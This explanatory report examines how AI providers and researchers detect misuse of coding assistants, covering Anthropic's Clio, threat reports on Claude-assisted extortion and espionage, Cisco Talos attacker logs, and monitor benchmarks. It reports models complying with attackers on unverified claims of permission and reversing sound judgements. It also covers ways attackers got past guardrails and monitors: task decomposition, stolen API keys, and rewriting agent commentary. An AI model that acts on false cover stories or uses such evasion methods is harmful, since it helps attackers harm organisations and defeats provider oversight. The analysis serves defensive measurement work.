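### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool of the same name that lets Anthropic's staff see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for. Software turns these descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and uses them to group the conversations. Another model gives each group a title and a summary and arranges the groups under broader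 headings. On 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To protect privacy, the models leave out personal details and Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Safety investigations drop the minimum group size, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. One such investigation found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a monitor judging each one separately would have been right to pass it. The accounts broke the rules by coordinating to produce spam.

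Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it looked. For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Groups with low scores but many flags probably contained false positives, and groups with high scores but few flags probably contained false negatives.

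The false positives included job applications, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and several groups of programming questions related to security or networking. Anthropic therefore knew in 2024 that its classifiers over-flagged these questions, well before Claude Code users complained about the cyber blocks. The misses that Tamkin and colleagues list all involve sexual or violent content. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a group of conversations about unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

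That 31% is not a recall figure, because some conversations in the group may have been permitted. The comparison also treats Claude's scores as correct, so it can't reveal violations that both Claude and the classifiers miss.

Averages can hide rare violations too. Suppose a group contains 1,000 conversations about building online shops, and the one about a drug marketplace scores 5 while the others score 1. The group's average is 1.004. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. The misses they list include no coding tasks, but that is weak evidence that the classifiers caught the disallowed ones.

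### Summarising one user's activity

Anthropic's second method, hierarchical summarisation, examines one user's activity in depth, whereas Clio looks for patterns across many users. The company developed it for computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a desktop, according to *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The two are easier to tell apart from hundreds of requests than from one.

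The method first uses a model to condense each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user seemed to want and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns the activity a level of harm and cites the interactions that support its conclusion, so a reviewer can check the originals.

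The model can also report harms that its instructions don't list. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. A classifier trained on known kinds of misuse is less likely to do this.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-step summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the final harm ratings but published neither. The recall figure might have been too high, because reviewers read the summary first and checked the original prompts if they agreed that it suggested a violation. They could easily have missed a violation that the summary left out.

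A false cover story is a particular problem for this method. If a user claims in every session to be an authorised security tester, the summaries may all repeat the claim, and the repetition may make it look better supported in the final report. But the user's history can also contradict the story, because a tester with a real contract is unlikely to attack a hospital, a church and a government office in the same month.

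Sumers and colleagues called the method early research and planned to extend it to advanced cyber misuse. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* still described Clio as a current tool in November 2025. By then, Clio had helped the company find a malware developer.

### The cases of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the clearest early example of a Claude Code user whose misuse was missed at the time. One criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords, modified attack tools to avoid detection, and sorted the stolen files. It also wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000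 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had presented all of this as authorised security testing.

Anthropic found the operation through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for suspicious activity rather than respond to a routine alert. The company banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity, and added a detection method so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar behaviour. These changes suggest that the standard process had missed the operation or had not flagged it strongly enough for anyone to act. Anthropic also used threat hunting to find a Chinese group that had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets and appeared to have broken into major telecommunications providers.

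The second Claude-assisted business in the August report sold ransomware. The UK-based seller seemed unable to write the encryption or evasion techniques without Claude, yet offered finished packages for $400 to $1,200 through an onion site and several criminal forums. The first advertisement dates from January 2025, so the product was already on sale when Anthropic banned the account. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the ban or explain how it noticed the seller.

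Anthropic later added ways to detect malware that users upload or modify, as well as malware that Claude generates. Checking uploads could catch a user who submits existing ransomware and asks only for a faster way to process files.

Clio led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude.ai, Claude Code and the API to build malware disguised as Zoom and cryptocurrency trading tools. Clio is supposed to be bad at finding lone offenders like this one. The developer's methodical, repeated work on the code may have created enough of a pattern for Clio to detect, and safety investigations don't discard small groups. But samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so even a daily review would probably have been too late to stop its release.

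In another case, North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, and the wages went to the regime. About 61% of their activity was front-end development (building the part of a website that users see), and another 26% was scripting and general programming. A monitor that read only the coding requests would have had almost no reason to flag them. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and then found more through private exchanges of threat intelligence.

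Outside information helped more directly against another North Korean group, which distributes malware through fake job interviews. In October 2024, the group created four Claude accounts using internet addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to it. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts before the group sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. The accounts' links to known attackers were enough for the bans, so the monitor didn't have to assess any task.

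In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that this approach has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download similar frameworks, which divide an attack among several AI agents and run each stage automatically.

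### Stolen keys and the cases of 2026

That September 2026 report covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows the main cyber cases and how far the attackers got.

| Operators | Targets | What they completed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | took emails from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records |
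| suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | companies in several industries | took over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | about 50 organisations | took student data and citizen records, and found new flaws in security products |
| one French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, including political parties and media | got into at least 14 of them |
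| Russian-speaking extortion group | about 30 AI companies in four days, after an earlier break-in at an AI vendor | stole the vendor's AI access keys but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |

These attackers had AI do work that once required a team. The Russian espionage group, for example, ran agents that checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they couldn't. People still chose the targets and adjusted the instructions.

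Anthropic banned accounts, shared intelligence and strengthened its safeguards, but it describes those changes in much less detail than it did in 2025. It also doesn't explain how it first noticed any of the cyber cases. It does say that it found an influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

Several of the attackers used stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The hacktivist used them for an entire month-long campaign, switching between keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

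An invented example shows why this makes account history less useful. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of an attacker's sessions and 1% of permitted ones. An attacker who runs 300 sessions on one account gets about 30 flags, while an ordinary developer with 300 sessions gets about three, so the attacker's account stands out. If the attacker instead spreads the 300 sessions over 30 stolen keys, each belonging to a developer who also runs 300 sessions, each key gets about four flags instead of three, and no account looks unusual.

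Stolen keys also weaken identity verification, because the provider has verified the owner, not the thief. To notice the theft, the provider would need other evidence, such as requests that suddenly come from a new network or in a different language. It would also have to avoid banning the owner, who is another victim.

### What the threat reports can show

All these reports start from misuse that Anthropic detected, so they can't show what share of misuse it missed. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they probably make attackers look more capable than they usually are.

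The reports show that serious misuse got through. The Vietnamese campaign lasted nine months and the hacktivist's lasted one month. Anthropic eventually caught these attackers, but others may have continued for longer or stopped before anyone noticed.

The absence of cases on some models is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and cites their extra safeguards as an explanation. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers may also have preferred the cheaper models with fewer blocks, or Anthropic may have overlooked some attackers.

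Anthropic could make the reports more informative by publishing how many of each attacker's sessions its routine monitors had flagged before the investigation began. If the monitors had flagged 20 of an attacker's 500 disallowed sessions, recall for that attacker would be 4%. The average over all known attackers would be much closer to a recall figure than a list of bans is, but it would probably be too high, because an attacker whose sessions are never flagged is less likely to become a known case.

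### Evidence from the attackers' machines

Researchers outside the company can look for misuse by studying attackers instead of flagged sessions. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by the security research group Cisco Talos on 4 August 2026, draws on prompt logs and configuration files from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. An attacker's local log exists whether or not the provider flagged the session, so it can reveal misuse that the provider missed.

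Talos concluded that guardrails gave little protection across all the models and platforms it examined. Attackers rarely needed technical tricks. Many claimed to own the system or to have permission, and others split the task into smaller requests, a method called decomposition that researchers have also tested in experiments.

One attacker asked for a tool to flood servers with traffic, supposedly to test the attacker's own defences. The model supplied a working version and became suspicious only later, when the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. It then objected repeatedly, but the attacker already had the basic tool. In another case, a model recognised that a bulk email would mislead people who had never signed up for the service. It reversed its judgement when the sender claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users.

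Talos also found refusals that worked. Models asked some would-be bug hunters for proof of authorisation, and one model declined to run an exploit against a live website. When a model resisted helping a Spanish-speaking attacker find flaws in Telegram apps, the attacker switched to an uncensored model and succeeded. Talos counts this as evidence against guardrails because the attack went ahead, but the first model's guardrails did work.

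Most of these results concern refusals by the assistant and reveal little about monitors. A monitor that runs afterwards on the provider's servers leaves no trace in a log on the attacker's machine. Even if the model did everything an attacker asked, the provider could still have banned them the next day. Talos's evidence therefore doesn't show whether monitors later caught many of these attackers or none.

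Some of the cases don't test guardrails. Talos recovered the instruction files and resulting tools of a French-speaking attacker who collected stolen passwords, but no conversations. In a case of illicit cryptocurrency mining, the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining software. Some of the help that models gave may also have been proper, because Talos couldn't always determine whether people doing security tests had permission, and it judged at least one of them to be a legitimate researcher.

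How Talos obtained its sample matters even more. Talos calls the collection significant but doesn't say how many logs it contains or how they were selected. The group's podcast, Beers with Talos, mentions accidental leaks of attackers' infrastructure, and the article notes that attackers make mistakes. A collection like this will contain few people who gave up early. Suppose 1,000 people try to build attack tools, and refusals stop 900 of them on the first day. The other 100 each set up a server, and researchers later find logs on 20 of those servers. The assistant complied in all 20 cases, even though refusals stopped 90% of the attempts.

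The sample could also be biased in the other direction. Skilled attackers who delete their logs and secure their servers would rarely appear in it, and they may get past guardrails more easily than the people Talos found. The findings are good evidence that simple, unverified claims of permission often work, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many of each group are missing.

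Talos's logs could still help to measure monitors. If Talos gave the session details to the providers, each provider could count how many of those sessions its monitors had already flagged. This would estimate recall on misuse that was found independently of the provider's own detection, though only for attackers careless enough to leave logs. Lovable made a similar comparison when it matched phishing sites that Proofpoint had found against its own records.

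### Traffic that the monitor never receives

A monitor can also fail because it isn't running. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that an internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging of its biology classifiers for about 133 million exchanges involving contractors. This happened outside coding, but the same mistake could affect any monitor. Recall on a test set doesn't account for traffic the monitor never receives. If a classifier has a recall of 95% but receives only 80% of the disallowed requests, it catches 76% of the total. Switching off the logs makes the gap harder to notice, because reviewers can't distinguish traffic with no violations from traffic that nobody checked. A provider can look for such gaps by comparing the number of requests the assistant answered with the number the monitor scored, separately for each type of account.

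## Two experiments on reading the request or the agent's actions

In an experiment, unlike in real traffic, researchers know which tasks are harmful because they wrote or chose them, so they can count how many harmful tasks a monitor misses. Two experiments from 2026 compared checks of the user's request with checks of the agent's actions. The first tested coding agents on cybersecurity tasks. The second covered a wider range of work and also measured whether each flag came in time to prevent harm.

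### Requests that don't state their purpose

A user's stated purpose can determine whether a model helps. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* presents two prompts that ask for identical actions but state different intentions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Irregular argues that refusals should depend on a request's technical content, because malicious users can hide their intentions.

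Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, tested coding agents on requests that don't state their intent. The Purdue University researchers note that a prompt can describe a series of legitimate operations without revealing what they achieve together. In an invented example, a user asks for a program that copies a browser's profile folder to a remote server every night. The folder contains saved passwords, so the program could steal them. The request mentions neither passwords nor theft, so the agent has to infer the consequence.

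To build the test set, Xu and colleagues divided cybersecurity into areas and then into narrower topics, and generated requests across all of them that obscured the harmful purpose. A panel of language models then checked that each request still involved a harmful capability. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting set of about 2,200 samples covers far more of the field than existing cybersecurity test sets do and hides the intent better.

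The panel makes the test fairer. Without it, removing the stated purpose could turn some harmful requests into ordinary ones, and the test would penalise agents for helping with them. But the judges were language models too, so they may have rejected requests whose danger no language model recognises, which are the ones a monitor is most likely to miss. They may also have kept some requests with a common lawful use. The browser example could come from someone who wants a backup.

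Xu and colleagues ran nine models as agents in OpenHands, which *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an open-source framework for coding agents that can edit code, run commands and browse the web. They compared three ways of catching a harmful task:

- refusal on the prompt alone, where the agent decides from the request whether to help;
- a guardrail that checks every step as the agent works;
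- a dry run, where the model imagines the actions it would take and their likely consequences without carrying any of them out.

The step-by-step check detected significantly more harmful tasks than refusing based on the prompt alone, but still missed a "non-trivial fraction" of them. The dry run achieved "a meaningful portion" of the improvement. The paper's abstract gives no rates for any of the three methods. A significant improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 50% to 90%, and that difference matters to a provider deciding whether to pay for a check at every step. Performance also varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so even an exact average would depend on the mix of tasks in the test.

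The abstract reports no false-positive results either. Every sample in the set is meant to be harmful, so measuring false positives would require a matching set of permitted requests, such as requests for real backup programs that copy the same kinds of folders. The omission matters most for the step-by-step check because it runs many times in a long session.

The dry run is a promising compromise for a coding service because it happens before the agent has built anything, yet uses more evidence than the wording of the request. In the browser example, the model might predict that the program would upload a file of passwords. But the model sometimes has to open files before it can predict the result, such as when the user asks it to finish the functions marked TODO, so it may need to repeat the dry run as it gathers more information. The model that would do the work also makes the prediction,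 so if a false cover story misleads it, it may predict a harmless outcome.

Xu and colleagues presented the study in May 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Newer agents may fail at different rates, but a prompt check will still have little evidence for judging a request that leaves out its purpose.

### How the Oxford benchmark defines a timely flag

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the second experiment in October 2026. They built about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools, and ran 17 monitor configurations on them. The main test of misuse by users was decomposition.

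Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful projects and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm. Each harmful project consists of three to thirteen requests, typically seven. The dataset contains only the user's side of each conversation, so they had a language model, Gemma 4, write the agent's replies and invent the tools' output. They also made a harder version of each harmful conversation by inserting unrelated harmless requests between the harmful ones.

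The configurations differ in what the monitor sees, when it runs and how it scores. Four of them show how much these choices matter:

- The single-message monitor sees only the agent's current message and rates the action in it.
- The intent monitor sees the whole conversation so far. It runs at every message, including the user's, and rates how malicious the tasks are when taken together.
- The action monitor sees the same conversation but runs only at the agent's messages, and rates the agent's current action.
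- The quotation monitor uses two steps. One model call picks out suspicious quotes from the conversation, and another scores them without reading the rest.

The single-message, action and quotation monitors all focus on what the agent does. The intent monitor can react to a request before the agent responds.

A monitor raises its first flag at the first message whose score reaches the threshold. Pramod and colleagues count this flag as timely only if it falls inside the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes with the tool call that carries out the user's overall goal. In the earlier phishing example, the window lasts 44 messages, from message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, to message 68. The median window for decomposition is only ten messages.

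Any monitor's recall therefore splits into three parts:

recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

Two monitors with the same recall can therefore differ greatly in how much harm they prevent.

### High recall and poor timing

Pramod and colleagues first measured how well each monitor separates harmful conversations from harmless ones at any point. A conversation's score is the highest score the monitor gives to any of its messages. They then used AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

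The table shows the decomposition results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. The last two columns use thresholds at which the monitor flags no more than 10% of harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold for each column separately, so a monitor might not achieve both figures with the same threshold.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
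| Single-message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Three of the four monitors caught more than 90% of harmful conversations, but none first flagged inside the window in more than half of them. The intent monitor had the highest recall but the worst timing. The other part of the benchmark covers prompt injection, where an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads. There, the action monitor reached an AUC of 0.99, while the intent monitor reached 0.52, little better than guessing.

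Reading the whole conversation helped the intent monitor, which had a higher AUC for decomposition than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both. Padding the conversation with harmless requests did little to protect the attacker, lowering recall by at most five percentage points with Gemma 4.

Small models did fairly well as monitors. An action monitor using the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of 78% on the version without padding. With the 27-billion-parameter model, these rose to 0.95 and 95%. Longer reasoning improved results less reliably than using a larger model. When Qwen3.6 reasoned step by step before giving a score, it wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, and its AUC fell slightly with all four prompts. Gemma 4 improved a little with the same change, but wrote 49 to 80 times as much text.

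Among the trained classifiers, Qwen3Guard caught only 69% of these decomposed projects, though it had detected 94.9% of plainly harmful requests in the BELLS-O tests. Llama Guard 4 caught 83%, and 89% after the researchers replaced its standard categories with their own list of forbidden conduct. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison with BELLS-O, but Qwen3Guard's results suggest that a classifier can do well on plainly harmful requests and still miss many projects spread over many messages.

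### Why most of the badly timed flags are early

The timing figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same conversations on which they measured the results. A provider has to choose a threshold before applying it to new traffic. Pramod and colleagues imitated this by setting each threshold on 58 harmless conversations and testing it on the rest. The next table shows where the first flags fell in that test.

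| Monitor | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful: flagged early | Harmful: flagged in the window | Harmful: flagged late | Harmful: never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 9% | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Intent | 8% | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Action | 13% | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Quotation | 8% | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

The action monitor's timely share fell from 43% to 21%, while its recall rose slightly, to 96%. It also flagged 13% of harmless conversations instead of the intended 10%, which shows that 58 examples are too few to set a threshold reliably.

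Late flags were rare. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags, seven from each of three monitors, to find out what had triggered them. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner. Only one had no harmful content before it, because the agent had only read the user's own mailbox.

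Many of the intent monitor's early flags came just one message before the window opened. The window can open only at a message from the agent, but this monitor also runs on the user's messages, so it often flagged the request the agent was about to carry out. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best timely share rose from 17% to 41%. For a provider, a flag on the request may be more useful than one on the reply, because the system can stop the agent before it starts.

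The harm window is a poor fit for enforcing some usage policies. Under the labelling instructions, a draft isn't harmful until someone sends it. A provider that forbids writing phishing emails would want the flag at message 14, where the agent writes one, but the benchmark counts a flag there as too early. The problem is worse for coding assistants because the finished code is often the violation. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids creating malware as well as distributing it, so a monitor that waited for the user to deploy the malware would flag the violation too late.

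The timing results are more relevant to agents that act on the outside world, such as one that sends emails or logs in to accounts. Flagging such an agent during preparation may stop a project that would never have harmed anyone, and it gives a reviewer less evidence. If the agent has only looked up a company's login page, the record contains little to confirm what the user was planning, even if the flag was correct.

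### Whether flagging a refused request is an error

Pramod and colleagues also tested how monitors respond when the agent refuses. They took 548 harmful conversations and made copies of each in which the agent refuses to continue. In one copy it refuses at its first harmful step, in another at the step that would achieve the overall goal, and in a third at a point in between, where there was one. Each copy is identical to the original up to the refusal, so any difference in the monitor's response must come from what happens from that point on.

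The copies that end at the first harmful step are the most revealing, because in them the agent prepares but never does the harm. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, and with each threshold set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations, the results were:

| Monitor | Refused conversations flagged | Average score for the refusal itself (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 28% | 1.0 |
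| Action | 47% | 1.0 |
| Intent | 95% | 9.3 |

The action monitor correctly treated the refusal as harmless and flagged only the earlier preparation. The intent monitor gave the refusal a very high score. Pramod and colleagues explain that a refusal which mentions apparent fraud looks like confirmation to a monitor asked what the tasks are for. If the agent writes that it won't help because the emails look like phishing, that statement gives the intent monitor more evidence that the user wants to steal passwords.

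Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never carries out the harm. Under a usage policy, though, the user has requested a disallowed task even if the agent refuses it. In 2025, OpenAI described a monitor for Codex that flags user tasks that violate the company's policies, and that monitor would be right to flag many of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that suspicion is reasonable for a monitor designed to judge the request.

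A monitor's measured accuracy can vary greatly with the standard used to judge its flags. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, the agent refuses a disallowed task in 60, completes one in 40, and is asked only for permitted tasks in the other 900. A monitor flags 57 of the refusals, 36 of the completions and nine of the permitted conversations, or 102 in total. If a flag is correct whenever the user requested a disallowed task, 93 flags are correct, so precision is 91% and the false-positive rate is 1%. If a flag is correct only when the agent did harm by completing the task, 36 are correct, which lowers precision to 35% and raises the false-positive rate to almost 7%.

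The right standard depends on what the flag triggers. Blocking a conversation after the agent has refused prevents nothing, and sending it to a reviewer takes time the reviewer could spend on an attack in progress. Recording the refusal on the user's account can be worthwhile, because a refused user may rephrase the request or claim to have permission, as attackers did in the logs that Cisco Talos recovered. A provider could avoid much of the confusion by reporting results for refused and completed tasks separately.

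Some of the flags are unjustified under either standard, because some of the refused conversations contain only mild preparation, such as searching public pages. A flag at that stage is premature even if the user later asks for something forbidden. Also, Gemma 4 wrote all the refusals, following instructions to name the concern briefly. The intent monitor might react less strongly to refusals that gave no reason.

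### How far the results apply to coding assistants

Because one model simulated the replies and tool outputs, the conversations may contain clues that real ones lack. Gemma 4 had the user's overall goal in its input when it wrote each reply, and it sometimes started the harmful task before the user had asked for it. To test whether this affected the results, Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 of the harmful conversations without showing Gemma 4 the goal. The intent monitor's AUC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests that showing Gemma 4 the goal had little effect on the monitor's performance, but the test doesn't rule out other clues.

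Other models monitored about as well as Gemma 4. On the version without padding, an action monitor that used GPT-5.6 Luna had an AUC of 0.97, a recall of 96% and a best timely share of 49%. The result therefore doesn't depend on Gemma 4 recognising its own writing. But every monitor read the same simulated conversations, so any clues in them would have helped all the monitors.

Some of those conversations are probably easier to detect than real misuse. In the phishing example, the user finally asks the agent to send its findings to an address that begins with "financehacker". The 25 simulated tools include one called "create_virus", and any call to it would reveal the purpose. The single-message monitor's recall of 78% also suggests that the conversations are easy, because a monitor that saw the steps one at a time should have struggled if each had looked harmless. Part of its success is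 legitimate, because the agent usually does something plainly harmful before the end, such as logging in with a stolen password. But a user who wants code from a coding assistant may never need the agent to take such a step.

Most of the simulated tools have little to do with programming. The agent can run commands, copy code repositories and deploy services, but it can also send emails, make payments, search social media and generate pictures. Building a dark web marketplace would be a harder case for a monitor, because the agent could finish the code without harming anyone in the process.

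The benchmark also keeps each project within one conversation, so it doesn't test monitors against users who spread a project over several sessions or accounts. Pramod and colleagues list decomposition across sessions as a natural next step. Their results support giving a monitor the full record of a session, but they don't show how much account history would add.

Reading the full record takes a lot of compute in long sessions. A monitor that rereads everything at each new message processes about 16 times the text of a 30-message conversation, roughly the average length in the main decomposition set. For a coding session with 500 messages of similar length, it would process about 250 times the session's text. Running the monitor only at the agent's messages reduces the amount of text it processes, but that amount still grows much faster than the session.

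The labels are uncertain too. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, labelled where each harm window opens. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, it found no concretely harmful action by the agent, and the researchers left those out of the recall and timing figures. When a model from OpenAI independently labelled 40 conversations, it chose the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful, rather than when it happened.

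A real attacker would also adapt. In a small test, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 rewrite the agent's commentary in 40 decomposition conversations to make it look innocent. One rewritten conversation got past the action monitor at the threshold that allows 10% false positives. But Gemma couldn't change the user's requests or the agent's actions, while a real attacker can change both by asking differently. Pramod and colleagues point to SLEIGHT-Bench, a test from AI control in which the agent is the adversary and designs its actions to avoid notice. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6 failed to catch 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in any of ten attempts. Users of a coding assistant control less than such an agent does, so their success rate probably lies between these two results.

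### The 10% false-positive rate

Because violations are rare, the allowed false positive rate is the biggest obstacle to using these monitors in a product. A monitor that flags 10% of harmless conversations could still be useful as the first of two stages, since it would filter out the other 90%. But a first stage needs to use little compute, and the monitors with the highest recall reread the whole conversation repeatedly.

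A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a monitor can work at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that 5% of harmless conversations score higher than every harmful one, and the other 95% score lower than every harmful one. The AUC is 0.95, because a harmful conversation outscores a harmless one 95% of the time. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful conversation also flags at least 5% of the harmless ones, so a provider that can tolerate only 2% would catch no harmful conversations.

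Pramod and colleagues found a similar problem in the benchmark when they tried a limit of 2% with Gemma 4 and the three main monitors (single-message, intent and action) on both decomposition and prompt injection. Five of the six combinations had no usable threshold because too many harmless conversations received the highest scores, and raising the threshold can't separate them from harmful conversations with the same top score.

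Claude Haiku 4.5 did better at strict thresholds. The researchers ran it on a quarter of the conversations and took one whole-number score per message. At a threshold of 9, it flagged about 14% of harmless conversations. At 10, it flagged none of them and still caught 55% of the harmful ones. When it worked as an action monitor, almost four-fifths of those catches fell inside the harm window, probably because most of the preparation scored below the strict threshold.

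A provider with few violations might well prefer that result to 95% recall with 10% of harmless conversations flagged. But the test included only about 130 harmless conversations, so the true false-positive rate could be above 2%, or 20,000 mistaken flags per million harmless conversations. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

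## Test sets and the disagreement over what counts as malicious

A larger test gives a more reliable error rate only if its labels are right. Researchers have to decide which tasks are disallowed before they can count a monitor's mistakes, and they have done this in very different ways. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts from 2023 to 2025. Researchers built most of them to measure how often assistants refuse, but a provider could also run the prompts through a monitor to estimate its recall.

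### Why results from different collections can't be compared

The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and only about ten prompts in the smallest concern malware or hacking. The table shows other differences between four of them.

| Collection | Prompts | Content | Basis for the labels | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | direct requests about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation | the authors' judgement | models refused nearly all |
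| CySecBench | 12,662 | ten types of cyberattack | language models | a jailbreak succeeded on 17.4% of prompts with Claude and 88.4% with Gemini |
| CIRCLE | 1,260 | programs that use up a computer's processor, memory or disk | the author's judgement | GPT-4.1 refused 0.5% and o4-mini 7.1% |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,559 | innocent-looking requests from developers | services that list malicious web addresses | models wrote malicious code for 12.7% to 43.8% |

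Even within one test set, the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts. RMCBench tested eleven models on 473 prompts. The models refused 40.36% of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only 11.52% of requests to work on existing code, such as completing or translating it. About 60% of the prompts start from a description, so the overall rate was 28.71%. If the proportions had been reversed, the same models would have refused about 23%.

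None of the thirteen collections includes a standard measure of agreement between independent labellers. MalwareBench has a partial substitute, in which three experts rated 300 model responses and GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs about 80% of the time. But those ratings cover whether the model refused and how good its code was, not whether the requests were malicious.

### How five judges labelled each prompt

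Young and Moody's remedy is a shared bank of prompts labeled by several judges. For *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), they started with 17,175 prompts from four collections and kept 3,133. They dropped most of CySecBench because the prompts weren't phrased as requests for code, and used MalwareBench's 320 original requests instead of the 3,520 jailbreak versions. They then expanded the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight collections for *Code as a Weapon* (2026).

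The judges were five language models from different companies. Each labelled a prompt CODE if it asked for a working program, such as a keylogger (a program that records what someone types), or KNOWLEDGE if it asked for information, such as how keyloggers work. A label needed at least three votes. The votes on the expanded bank were:

| Votes for the winning label | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
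| Five | 5,134 | 76.9% |
| Four | 1,209 | 18.1% |
| Three | 328 | 4.9% |
| None (two votes each) | 4 | 0.1% |

This produced 4,748 CODE prompts and 1,923 KNOWLEDGE prompts. Young and Moody kept the four undecided prompts in the bank and published the votes, so other researchers can apply a stricter rule. Requiring unanimity, for example, would remove almost a quarter of the bank.

For 123 prompts there were at most four votes, because the service that ran one of the judges blocked the request. Young and Moody attribute this to a content filter, since the same prompts failed on every retry while harmless messages went through. The filter blocked 22% of the AdvBench prompts but only eight of the other 6,155, none of them from MalwareBench. These rates are not fair recall scores, because the filter may have been designed to stop other harms and each prompt arrived inside a request to classify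 it. Still, a provider that tested this filter only on AdvBench would not have learned that it let every MalwareBench prompt through.

### How to measure agreement

Young and Moody measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the 6,552 prompts with five valid labels, pairs of judges chose the same label 90.4% of the time on average. Most labels were CODE, so judges who labelled at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 58.8% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was therefore about (0.904 − 0.588) ÷ (1 − 0.588), or 0.767. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

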